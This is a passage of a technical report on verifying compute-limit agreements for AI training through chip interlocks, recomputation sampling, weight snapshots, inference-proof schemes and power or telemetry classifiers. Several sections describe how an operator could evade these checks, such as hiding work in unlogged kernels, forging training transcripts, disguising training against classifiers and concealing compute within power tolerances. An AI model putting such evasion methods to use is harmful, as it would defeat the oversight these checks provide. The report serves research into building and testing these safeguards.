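Many large models replace some of their layers with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel sub-networks. A router sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose there are eight experts and each of 1,000 tokens goes to two. The experts receive 2,000 tokens in total, but the split depends on the tokens themselves, so the developer can't say in advance whether the third expert will receive 100 or 600. The sizes of the matrices, and of the transfers if the experts are on different chips, are known only during the run. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026)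 describes this as a source of delay, because if the router may not drop any tokens, the host has to synchronise with the GPU to get the sizes of the next operations.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that a standard static graph can't describe such a model. A static declaration could still support a cap on operations if all the experts are the same size, because the total arithmetic for the 2,000 tokens is then the same however the router divides them. Developers can also give each expert a fixed number of places, which restores a fixed graph but wastes computation on empty places or drops tokens when an expert is full.

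According to *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026), production software for running finished models already records the step that generates tokens as a CUDA graph, Nvidia's format for a repeatable sequence of kernel launches, wherever the sizes allow. A guarantee processor could approve the recording once and then permit replays. But the flow of data can differ between replays. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the router still chooses experts for each token, even though every replay launches the same kernels.

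A launch log can also contain very little information. *FlashMoE* (2025) describes a single long-running kernel that does the work of up to 550 ordinary launches in a mixture-of-experts calculation. The log would record only one launch, so the checker would have to examine the kernel's code to learn more.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result from computability theory, states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no checker can accept arbitrary code and always correctly predict whether the code will train a model. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem but leave open how much it matters for accelerators.

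Undecidability probably matters less than it first appears, because a checker can refuse code that it can't analyse. Honeycomb does this, so developers sometimes have to rewrite safe kernels before the validator accepts them. A checker can also restrict developers to a language in which the check is decidable, such as fixed graphs without loops that depend on the data. A dynamic declaration needs no prediction, because it records only the operations that ran.

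The theorem doesn't rule out a cap on operations, because anyone can find out whether a program exceeds 10^26 operations on a given input by running it and stopping it at the limit. This is useless as a forecast, since it can take as much computation as the job itself, but a guarantee processor that counts operations during the run stops the job when it reaches the limit.

A dynamic record reveals a violation only when the job has reached it, or at the next periodic check. A delay of a few minutes in the count hardly matters for a training run that takes months. But the check may come too late to stop a single short transfer that the rule forbids, such as sending a model's weights to another cluster.

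Petrie and Aarne nevertheless recommend dynamic declarations as the main goal of an ambitious research programme. They expect this method to protect secrets better than manual audits, to be more reliable than guessing the type of job from its usage patterns, and to leave developers more freedom than a framework that restricts what they can run. They estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to build a description language and its checks, and about 4 more to build tools that translate kernels into that language.

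### How large the record becomes

Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that 1 kilobyte is enough to describe each one. A job on 100,000 accelerators would then produce 1 gigabyte of records a second. A million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes a second, which they note is more than a solid-state drive can write.

A recent measurement suggests that 10 kernels a second is far too low. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend chips. One training step contained 206,503 compute kernels. Communication took 40.76 seconds, or 52.2 percent of total kernel time, which was therefore about 78 seconds. If the kernel count and the kernel time cover the same chips, each chip ran about 2,600 compute kernels a second, not counting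 communication kernels.

| Kernels per second on each chip | Records from one chip | Records from 100,000 chips | One chip over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (assumed) | 10 kilobytes a second | 1 gigabyte a second | 26 gigabytes |
| 2,600 (from the Ascend trace) | 2.6 megabytes a second | 260 gigabytes a second | 6.7 terabytes |

The measured rate is still tiny compared with a NIC's traffic, so moving one chip's records is easy. Storage is a bigger problem, because Petrie and Aarne want each guarantee processor to keep months of records. A month fits on a cheap memory card at their assumed rate, but at the measured rate every accelerator needs several terabytes.

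Running a finished model can involve even more launches. *TaxBreak* (2026) counted 9,305 kernels per output token for OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, on an H100. Mixture-of-experts models launched 8 to 11 times as many kernels per token as comparable models without experts. If a check took 8 microseconds per launch, as in Honeycomb, and did not overlap with other work, it would add about 74 milliseconds per token for OLMoE. At the Ascend rate of 2,600 launches a second, the same check would take about 2 percent of the time.

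The records are very repetitive, so they can be shortened. OLMoE has only about 0.2 percent as many distinct kernel names as launches, so a short number could stand for each kernel. *Flare* (2025) reports that compression shrank the log of one training step for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 512 GPUs by a factor of about 12, from 5.5 gigabytes to 451 megabytes. The same factor would reduce 260 gigabytes a second to about 21. Records that are already compact might shrink less, because that log was in a wordy text format.

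*Flare* greatly reduces the volume of data by recording only the most important operations, mainly matrix multiplications and communication between GPUs. That works for diagnosing faults, where nobody is trying to deceive the software. But a developer who wanted to evade a cap could move multiplications into a kernel that the log omits.

Combining the records of many chips into one graph is a separate problem. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) used PyTorch's profiler, which produces one trace per chip. When many chips take part in the same exchange of data, their traces contain no shared identifier for it, so interlocks would have to add one. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processors analyse the graph jointly, for instance whenever the developer saves a copy of the weights, and keep only a summary. An operation cap doesn't need this graph, only a running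 total for each chip.

### Access only through a restricted framework

An agreement could limit what developers can send to the chip, rather than rely on analysing whatever they send. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the hardware accepts work only through a programming framework with a limited set of functions. The framework might leave out loops that depend on data, so that every job has a static graph. It might also require developers to enter the number and size of a model's layers, which would make a limit on model size trivial to check. Developers would be unable to write a job that breaks the rules, so there would be fewer false alarms to resolve.

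The inspected party controls the host that runs the framework, so the restriction works only if the interlock refuses kernels from any other source, for example by requiring a signature on each approved kernel. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch to save work, but warn that its code was not written to withstand attacks and may contain weaknesses. Mai and colleagues found it harder to make PyTorch use their validated kernels than to validate them, and ended up changing the software layer beneath PyTorch.

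Developers would also lose some speed under a framework that allowed only standard kernels, because they often write their own for new models. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that useful work rose from 11.67 to 34.22 percent of the Ascend chips' theoretical capacity after changes to kernels, parallelism and the division of work with the host. The paper's opening summary gives no separate figure for the kernels, but allowing only standard ones would lose part of this gain. The framework could allow new kernels after review, but each review would delay the developer and show the reviewer how the kernel works.

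### The chip has to execute what it receives

All these methods examine what goes into the chip. Petrie and Aarne would accept the kernels as a true record of the computation only if the guarantee processor reliably sees every kernel the accelerator receives and the accelerator can be trusted to follow them.

The first condition can fail without any manipulation, because some GPUs let a running kernel launch more kernels without a new command from the host. A checker on the link would miss these launches unless it had found them in the first kernel's code. Graviton left this kind of launch to future research.

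The second condition fails if someone has altered the firmware, or if the designer built in a hidden function. The host could then send a matrix multiplication of 2 × 10^11 FLOP and the interlock would record it correctly, while the chip carried out a different calculation on data already in its memory. Graviton and Honeycomb both assume that the GPU works as specified, which is reasonable for a customer who distrusts the cloud company more than the chip's manufacturer. A state checking accelerators that a rival made itself cannot assume this. Without an independent test of the results, it would have to trust the rival that the chips carry out the instructions they receive and nothing else.

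## What inputs, outputs and memory snapshots can prove

To test whether an accelerator carried out a declared operation, a checker can repeat part of the operation on hardware that the inspecting party trusts. If the two results differ by more than rounding can explain, the declaration was false. The test requires no knowledge of the chip's internals, so a state could use it on a rival's accelerators. It requires true copies of the inputs and the output, and getting these is harder than doing the arithmetic.

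### Recomputing part of an operation

In the layer from the earlier compute graph, the accelerator multiplies a batch *X* of 1,000 tokens by a weight matrix *W* with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, producing a result *Y* with 10 million entries. To test one entry, the guarantee processor reads one row of *X*, one column of *W* and the matching entry of *Y*, then recomputes that entry using about 20,000 FLOP. If the chip did something else and left arbitrary numbers in *Y*, testing almost any entry would reveal this.

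A careful cheater falsifies only a few results among many true ones. Divide the accelerator's output into blocks, and suppose the checker recomputes each block with probability *f*, independently of the others. One false block escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* false blocks all escape with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor as fast as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. It could recheck about 1/192 of the chip's work.

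| False blocks | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 percent |
| 10 | 5 percent |
| 192 | 63 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.5 percent |
| 2,000 | 99.997 percent |

Nobody could hide months of training with false results. If 1 percent of a chip's kernels are false, it produces 1,000 false results in under 40 seconds at 2,600 kernels a second, the rate measured on Huawei's Ascend chips.

These figures assume that the checker picks blocks independently. If it instead rechecked one full second out of every 192, a cheat that fits into one second would escape 99.5 percent of the time, however many blocks it falsified. The choice must also be unpredictable, because a cheater who knows which blocks the checker will pick can compute those honestly. The guarantee processor therefore needs a secure source of random numbers, and it must not reveal its choice before the accelerator has written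 the result.

The formula also assumes that the checker reads the accelerator's real memory and recognises every false block it tests. If rounding noise hides half of these blocks, the effective *f* is 1/384, and the chance of catching a cheat with 1,000 false blocks falls to about 93 percent.

Reading data is also likely to limit the guarantee processor's speed. An H100 needs about 0.2 milliseconds for the multiplication at 10^15 FLOP a second. Rechecking 1/192 of the entries one by one would mean fetching a row and a column each time, about 2 gigabytes in total, which takes 16 milliseconds over PCIe. If the processor instead rechecks a square patch of *Y*, 228 entries wide, it can reuse each row and column and read only 9 megabytes. That takes about 0.07 milliseconds, which is fast enough to keep up with the H100.

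Freivalds' algorithm tests the whole product at once. The checker draws a random vector *r* and compares *X*(*Wr*) with *Yr*. This takes about 1/800 of the original arithmetic, but the checker has to read all three matrices, so the method suits a checker inside the HBM better than one on the PCIe link.

The checks are also hard to time. In training, the accelerator overwrites *W* at the end of every step, so the checker has to read its sample before then or make the job wait. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could open loopholes, while strict timing requirements could prevent the overlapping operations that make training efficient.

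Even a perfect check proves only that *Y* is the product of *X* and *W*. A chip could use half its capacity for the declared job and the other half for a secret one, and still pass every test.

### Snapshots of a training run

Recomputation tests single operations while the job runs, but an inspector who arrives months later needs evidence about the whole run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes getting that evidence from the weights. A large model is spread over many chips, each holding a shard of millions or billions of weights. Anything other than the original training is unlikely to produce exactly the same weights, so one shard can identify a run.

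The audit has six steps:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies its shard to the owner's storage. If the times were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights beforehand.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the settings, the random seed, the data in order and regular checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights.
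4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching shard and the transcript of the run it came from.
6. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and compare the results with the transcript.

Inspectors would need to visit few chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and breaks the cap of 10^26 FLOP. In Shavit's calculation, a snapshot counts as evidence only once the run has passed a threshold, and detection is guaranteed only for runs that reach twice that threshold, so the inspectors set the threshold at half the cap, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the second half of the run takes a year, that half occupies at least 1,600 chips.

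Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives a 95 percent chance of at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 1.5 percent chance of holding evidence. About 150 inspections spread over the year are enough for a 90 percent chance of finding some.

Smaller runs take far more work to find. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Shavit estimates roughly 24,000 inspections a year for the same stock of chips. He also estimates that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

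### Forged transcripts

A snapshot's value as evidence depends on the transcript that explains it. Shavit took the replay test from research on "proof of learning", which was meant to let developers prove they own a model. Other researchers had already found forged transcripts that pass the original test. A treaty needs a stronger test, because the developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to use more computation to forge a transcript than the training run required.

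In a simple forgery, the developer might claim that the shard was the random starting point of a new run, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed, so that inspectors can regenerate those weights.

The developer could also be required to store a hash of the data and settings before training starts. At that point nobody knows which weights a later snapshot will record, so it is hard to prepare a false training history that leads to those weights. This doesn't work easily for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data as it learns.

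Random sampling has another weakness. A developer who trained in secret could start the transcript with genuinely random weights and falsify only the segment in which they turn into the secretly trained ones. If the inspectors repeat 1 percent of segments at random, they miss that segment 99 percent of the time, so they also have to look for suspicious segments. The original research proposed a rule for choosing these, but later forgeries evaded it. Shavit notes that the inspectors have one advantage, which is that the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests they will use. They largely lose this advantage if the checking logic is public, as it would be in a flexHEG device.

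Repeating 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 12 days at full speed. Storage may be a bigger burden. The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each, so hourly checkpoints over 90 days would fill about 7 petabytes. That excludes the optimiser's data, which the replay also needs. Less frequent checkpoints save space but make each replay longer, so it drifts further from the original.

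### Why honest results differ

Replays drift from the original results because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. The common 16-bit format bf16 stores only eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a chip rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order of additions depends on the type of GPU, the kernel and how many requests the server handles at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests can also affect which experts process a token.

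*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that ran the same input through the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, although the software always chose the likeliest token. That earlier research also showed that special kernels can remove much of this variation if the model, software and hardware stay the same. A checker could then require the outputs to match exactly. An agreement could require such kernels, but developers use many types of GPU and write their own kernels, so Karvonen and colleagues expect checkers to still need statistical tests.

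A statistical test needs a tolerance. To set it, the checker runs the declared job honestly on every kind of hardware and software that the rules accept, records how much the results differ, and puts the tolerance just above that normal range. Any difference within the tolerance passes, even if a deliberate change caused it.

Small deviations can also add up during training. Each replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint, so the test allows a new deviation up to the tolerance in every segment. Over 1,000 segments, a developer who pushes the weights in the same direction each time could in principle move them by up to 1,000 times the tolerance.

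### Experiments with finished models

Two research groups have measured how well such tests work for inference, the running of a trained model. In both studies, the verifier repeats the calculation with its own copy of the declared model. This is much faster than the original run because the verifier already has the whole text and can process it in one pass instead of generating tokens one at a time.

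*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares intermediate results from the model's last layer. For every 32 new tokens, the provider stores the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, in a compressed proof of 258 bytes. Storing all the values would take 262 kilobytes. The verifier recomputes the 128 values and counts how many have the wrong order of magnitude. It rejects the proof if more than 38 do or if the remaining digits differ too much.

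In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different GPUs and kernels produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. They report no false alarms and no missed changes. On a model with 13 billion parameters, making the proof added 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds. The cryptographic proof they used for comparison took 986 seconds per token.

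The changes in these tests were fairly large. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between calculations with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and they expect light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues judged TOPLOC's single fixed threshold unsuccessful at detecting such minor deviations.

TOPLOC also can't show which model generated the text. A provider could generate it with a cheap model, run it once through the declared model and submit a valid proof. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, can catch this because it checks how each token was chosen. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed of the random numbers, it can predict the choice. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens match the prediction.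 For the others, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for the predicted token, and it averages this gap over many tokens.

The table shows how many tokens Token-DiFR needed when the test allowed false alarms in 1 percent of honest batches. The last column combines honest runs on A100 and H200 GPUs.

| Change | Two models with 8 billion parameters | Mixture-of-experts model on mixed hardware |
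|---|---|---|
| Weights cut from 16 to 4 bits | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | Detected, but no figure given |
| Randomness setting 10 percent too high | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it detected all these changes in the mixture-of-experts model too. Combining the scores differently improved the results in the mixed case. However, Karvonen and colleagues had left one honest software package out of this comparison because its results deviated about as much as those of the 8-bit change. Someone has to decide whether such a package is acceptable, and in a treaty both sides would have to agree on the list of acceptable packages.

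The false-alarm rate matters more for an interlock than for a customer checking a cloud company. An interlock that tested 1,000 honest batches a day and stopped every batch that failed would stop about ten of them. To reduce false alarms, it would need a stricter threshold for declaring a failure or several failures in a row before it stopped anything, and either would require testing more tokens.

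A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed intermediate results and detects 4-bit weights from just two tokens. The provider has to change its software to record these results, and, like TOPLOC, the method cannot show who wrote the text.

Verification can also take less computation if it covers only a sample. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning project that used TOPLOC to check machines its organisers didn't control. Checking outputs took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate them, and the organisers could reduce the work further by checking only random batches. Providers who can't predict which batches will be checked risk a penalty each time they falsify one.

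Neither experiment tested training, where an error changes the weights and so affects every later step. An error in inference affects only the text being generated, so the low error rates for inference are weak evidence of how well an inspector could replay a training run.

### What snapshots miss

With one snapshot every ten days, a two-day job has only an 18 percent chance of leaving a trace on a chip it uses. A two-day job on 1,000 chips would leave evidence on about 180 of them, but inspectors who visit 150 of 100,000 chips in a year would probably miss them all. On H100s, that job would use about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is tiny compared with the cap but could be enough to adapt a finished model to a forbidden purpose.

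Shavit's firmware copies only the part of memory that holds the weights. Different programs store the weights in different places, so the developer has to declare where they are. With a false declaration, the developer could keep a second model in memory that the firmware doesn't copy. Shavit suggests recording the declared regions together with the machine code, so that inspectors can check the declaration later. Alternatively, a server that the inspectors trust could approve the code beforehand. Copying the entire memory avoids the problem but takes longer and includes users' private data.

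Some chips do no AI work, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling. He would therefore leave some chips unmonitored, and the audit would prove nothing about them. A transcript also lists the training data without showing whether it came from people or from an earlier, undeclared run, so any count of operations could miss that run.

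### Whether the memory readings are real

All these checks fail if an attacker falsifies the memory readings on their way over PCIe. An altered accelerator could also supply false data, because its own circuits answer the checker's requests.

Forging the answers may also take little computation. If the guarantee processor requests one row of *X*, one column of *W* and one entry of *Y*, the attacker can invent the row and the column, compute the entry with 20,000 FLOP and return all three without performing the other 2 × 10^11 FLOP.

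To prevent this, the design could require the accelerator to commit to its results first. The accelerator would hash *X*, *W* and *Y* block by block and send the hashes to the guarantee processor, which would only then choose what to read. An attacker would have to fix all of *Y* before knowing which part will be read, and so would have to do nearly all the declared work. If the declared work fills the chip's capacity, little is left for a secret job. An untrusted accelerator can compute the hashes, because a false hash won't match the data it later returns. But hashing every result takes time and adds memory traffic.

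Network traffic provides a second safeguard, because data that a chip sends to other racks passes through the interlock. The attacker therefore can't show the interlock different data from what the other chips receive. In a training run across many racks, the chips regularly exchange gradients, and the interlock could check whether these agree with the memory readings. This safeguard doesn't cover work that stays inside a rack.

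The accelerator may also block the checker from reading its memory, because a checker counts as an outside device. Nvidia's did this in April 2025 when confidential computing was on. To support both confidential computing and memory checks, Nvidia would have to give the checker access to the protected memory, presumably after the checker had proved its identity by attestation. Customers would then have to trust the checker with everything in that memory.

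### What stays private

Recomputation gives the guarantee processor access to weights, training data and users' messages. If it checks them inside the secure enclosure, only the signed certificate has to leave. Petrie and colleagues add that the processors can combine their measurements, so the certificate can show that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP without giving the exact figure.

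Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information about the figure being checked. If a rival is allowed to repeat the question with different limits, 20 answers are enough to narrow the figure to about a millionth of the original range. An agreement therefore has to fix the questions in advance or limit their number.

Local checking works best for small calculations. TOPLOC and Token-DiFR need a complete copy of the model and enough computing power to run it, and a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the accelerator's speed could run the model only for an occasional sample. Replaying training takes even more computing power, so Shavit proposes doing it in a trusted cluster with no outside connections. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript and later loads the files themselves into the cluster. The cluster compares them with the hashes, runs the tests and reports the result.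 Both sides have to trust this cluster, so it raises the same questions about hidden functions as the accelerators do.

Petrie and Aarne also describe less private options that need less technology. Developers could keep detailed logs on site and open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or release the logs after a delay, once the secrets in them have lost some of their value. In both cases people read the logs, so a skilled auditor can ask about things that no automatic test covers, but the auditor also learns how the developer works.

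## What power draw and other usage metrics can show

Recomputation can confirm that a chip did its declared work, but not that it did nothing else. Usage metrics can help reveal secret work, because it also draws power, heats the chip and takes up memory. The sensors and counters only take readings, so the guarantee processor has to act on them. The readings are indirect evidence, and very different jobs can produce similar ones. If secret work is rare, even a monitor that is right 98 percent of the time can still raise mostly false alarms.

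### Where the readings come from

| Source | What it measures | How often | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters on the chip | Details of each kernel, such as its use of memory and arithmetic circuits | Once per kernel | The operator, through the host's software |
| Driver telemetry | Utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds, PCIe traffic | About once a second, or somewhat faster | The operator, through the host's software |
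| Current probe on the GPU's power cable | Rapid changes in current | Thousands to millions of times a second | Someone with physical access to the probe |
| Meter for a whole data centre | Total power draw | Depends on the meter | Someone with physical access to the supply |

Performance counters give the most detail but are the least practical. WAVE, a method published by Xu and colleagues in 2026, reads 24 of them for each kernel to tell families of inference jobs apart. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts WAVE's accuracy at 87 to 93 percent and its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, which means a one-hour job takes 13 to 54 hours. The delay comes from Nsight Compute, an Nvidia kernel-debugging tool that was never meant to run continuously. WAVE could suit occasional spot checks, but not constant monitoring.

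Confidential computing is another obstacle. Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters in confidential-computing mode, because detailed counts could reveal something about the protected job. It is unclear whether newer chips also disable them. A guarantee processor with its own protected connection could in principle read the counters without passing them to the host, but Nvidia would have to build that connection.

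The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) provides driver telemetry, a handful of general readings, on every recent Nvidia GPU, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job.

### Recognising training from nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether this telemetry is enough to tell training from other work. They recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They report 162 distinct workloads, although their breakdown adds up to about 150. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 inference, and 185 other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

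They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, then classified each window.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows classified correctly | 98.2 percent |
| Training windows recognised as training (recall) | 98.9 percent |
| Other windows wrongly classified as training (false-positive rate) | 3.06 percent |

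Shortening the windows to 5 seconds made almost no difference. The pattern over time matters more than the average level. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training.

When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, the classifier was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work run on the ninth, whichever model was left out. Training on only one data-centre GPU still gave more than 90 percent accuracy on other data-centre GPUs. But when the classifier was trained on only one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50 percent, which is worse than guessing. A regulator therefore can't assume that a monitor developed on cheap consumer GPUs will work in a data centre.

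These runs used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and none included a service answering many users at once. The false-positive rate in a real data centre could be quite different.

### When the operator disguises training

Rahman and Tajdari also developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. To estimate how well it would perform on a new disguise, they trained it without one family and then tested it on that family.

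| Test | Accuracy or detection rate |
|---|---|
| Unseen disguises, developed without access to the classifier | 95.2 percent on average |
| All unseen disguises | 92.2 percent on average |
| Unseen disguises spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6 percent |
| Hardest unseen family | 42.6 percent |

Detection was worst when the evader could study the classifier, falling to as little as 6 percent before retraining. After retraining, it was between 43 and 87 percent for the disguises that the researchers had left out of the retraining. Rahman and Tajdari treat this kind of access as a disaster scenario in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. For flexHEG it could be the normal case, because the guarantee processor's checking logic would be public. The parties could keep the classifier secret, but then a state would have to let a rule it can't inspect block its own chips.

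Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy gives the monitor a lasting advantage. Training on a given number of tokens uses about three times as much energy as running the model on them, because training includes a backward pass. This is a good argument if the monitor knows how many tokens the chip processed. If it doesn't, a small amount of training can use the same energy as a larger amount of inference.

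### Measuring without the operator's software

The NVML results hold only if the operator can't alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say this requires a tamper-resistant way to read the values, a signature on each reading, and secure boot for the monitoring software. A guarantee processor could supply the signatures and secure boot, but a tamper-resistant way to read the values depends on the accelerator's designer.

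An external sensor can measure power draw without relying on the chip's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each step, when the weights were updated.

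A slower sensor may be enough, since accuracy was still 94.6 percent with only one in 256 of the samples. It would also reveal less about the job, which matters because other researchers have recovered network architectures and even weights from physical emissions.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent in the examples they report. When a disguise was new to the classifier, the classifier still caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the four. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and adding a rule that detects the dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

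Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the operator may have altered both the host and the GPU. An inspector gives the GPU four tasks and times its answers. Three of them keep its arithmetic circuits or memory busy, so an answer comes late if another job is using the same parts. For the fourth, the inspector stores 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's HBM and at random moments requests a hash that can only be computed by reading that data. If the data has moved to the host's memory, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer.

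The first three tasks run constantly, so they use power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test takes little time or power but occupies most of the HBM, which large models need. All four can show that something is competing for the chip, but not what it is. Monfared and colleagues used language models as the competing jobs and did not measure how often the tests would miss a violation or raise a false alarm, so their results are not directly comparable with NVML's 98.2 percent. The tests could still show a regulator that a supposedly idle chip is busy.

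Meters for a whole data centre are easier to install but can't measure a single chip's power use. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and the size of that load doesn't distinguish it from other large consumers. How the load varies over time might distinguish it, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that tracks the regular cycle of training steps in a site's total power. The evidence for the detector comes from simulated power traces, so it still needs testing on a real site.

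### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier that looks for training needs examples of training and of the ways to disguise it. A monitor can instead record the permitted work and raise an alarm when the chip does anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small language model. The monitor's reference covered three kinds of declared work: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive five-second windows looked unlike the reference.

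The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, usually within about 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test was easier than a real deployment because the disguises did not adapt to the monitor and the operator had only three kinds of work to declare.

The monitor's performance depends heavily on its reference. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. Inspectors would notice this mistake at once, but another was harder to spot. The reference has two parts, one for training the monitor to recognize declared work and one for setting the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included idling only in the second part, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on text generation or idling.

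Inspectors can detect this failure by running known training as a test. But if the reference recordings used to set the threshold include a small amount of training, the monitor can miss one disguised job while still catching more than 99 percent of undisguised training. Inspectors therefore have to make sure nothing else runs while they make those recordings.

The references also need to come from more than one recording session. In a rough check, using references from a single day led to flags on 29 percent of the same kind of text generation on other days.

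### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

The probes in these two studies measure changes in current, not its steady level, so they can't give the total energy. A meter that does measure energy faces a different problem, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined on Nvidia's A100. The total has three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

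The meter measures only the total energy used by all operations. The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even when inspectors have confirmed that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending on the data and other conditions. Inspectors therefore have to accept any total that the declared work could produce at 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the declared work uses only 1.10, the remaining energy can go to hidden operations.

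Suppose the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity. The hidden work, measured in the same unit, can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × 2

The 0.51 is the lowest estimated energy for a hidden operation, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The factor of 2 reflects that hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where both equal about 1.16, so in the worst case the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do in the declared format.

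The 116 percent figure is an upper limit that real jobs may never reach. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than an honest job could. The true worst case is therefore between 41 and 116 percent, and that range is too wide for an inspector to calculate the total number of operations from power draw alone.

More information narrows the range. If inspectors can repeat the declared work on their own hardware and know the chip's clock speed, the upper limit falls to 34 percent. If they also assume that hidden operations use as much energy as those in real language-model layers, it falls to 7.1 percent, and a tighter estimate of the overhead brings it to 5.9 percent. Repeating the work barely helps without the clock speed, which NVML reports but the operator could falsify. A guarantee processor with a trustworthy clock-speed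 reading from the chip would therefore make an external power meter much more useful.

### Which model, which data and what purpose

Under good conditions, usage metrics can show that a chip is busy, roughly bound how much work it does, and separate training from inference. Training steps look similar from one model to the next, so classifiers that use these metrics work on unfamiliar models but can't identify which model is being trained. They also can't distinguish medical records from chess games in the training data, or a developer building a tutor from one building a hacking tool.

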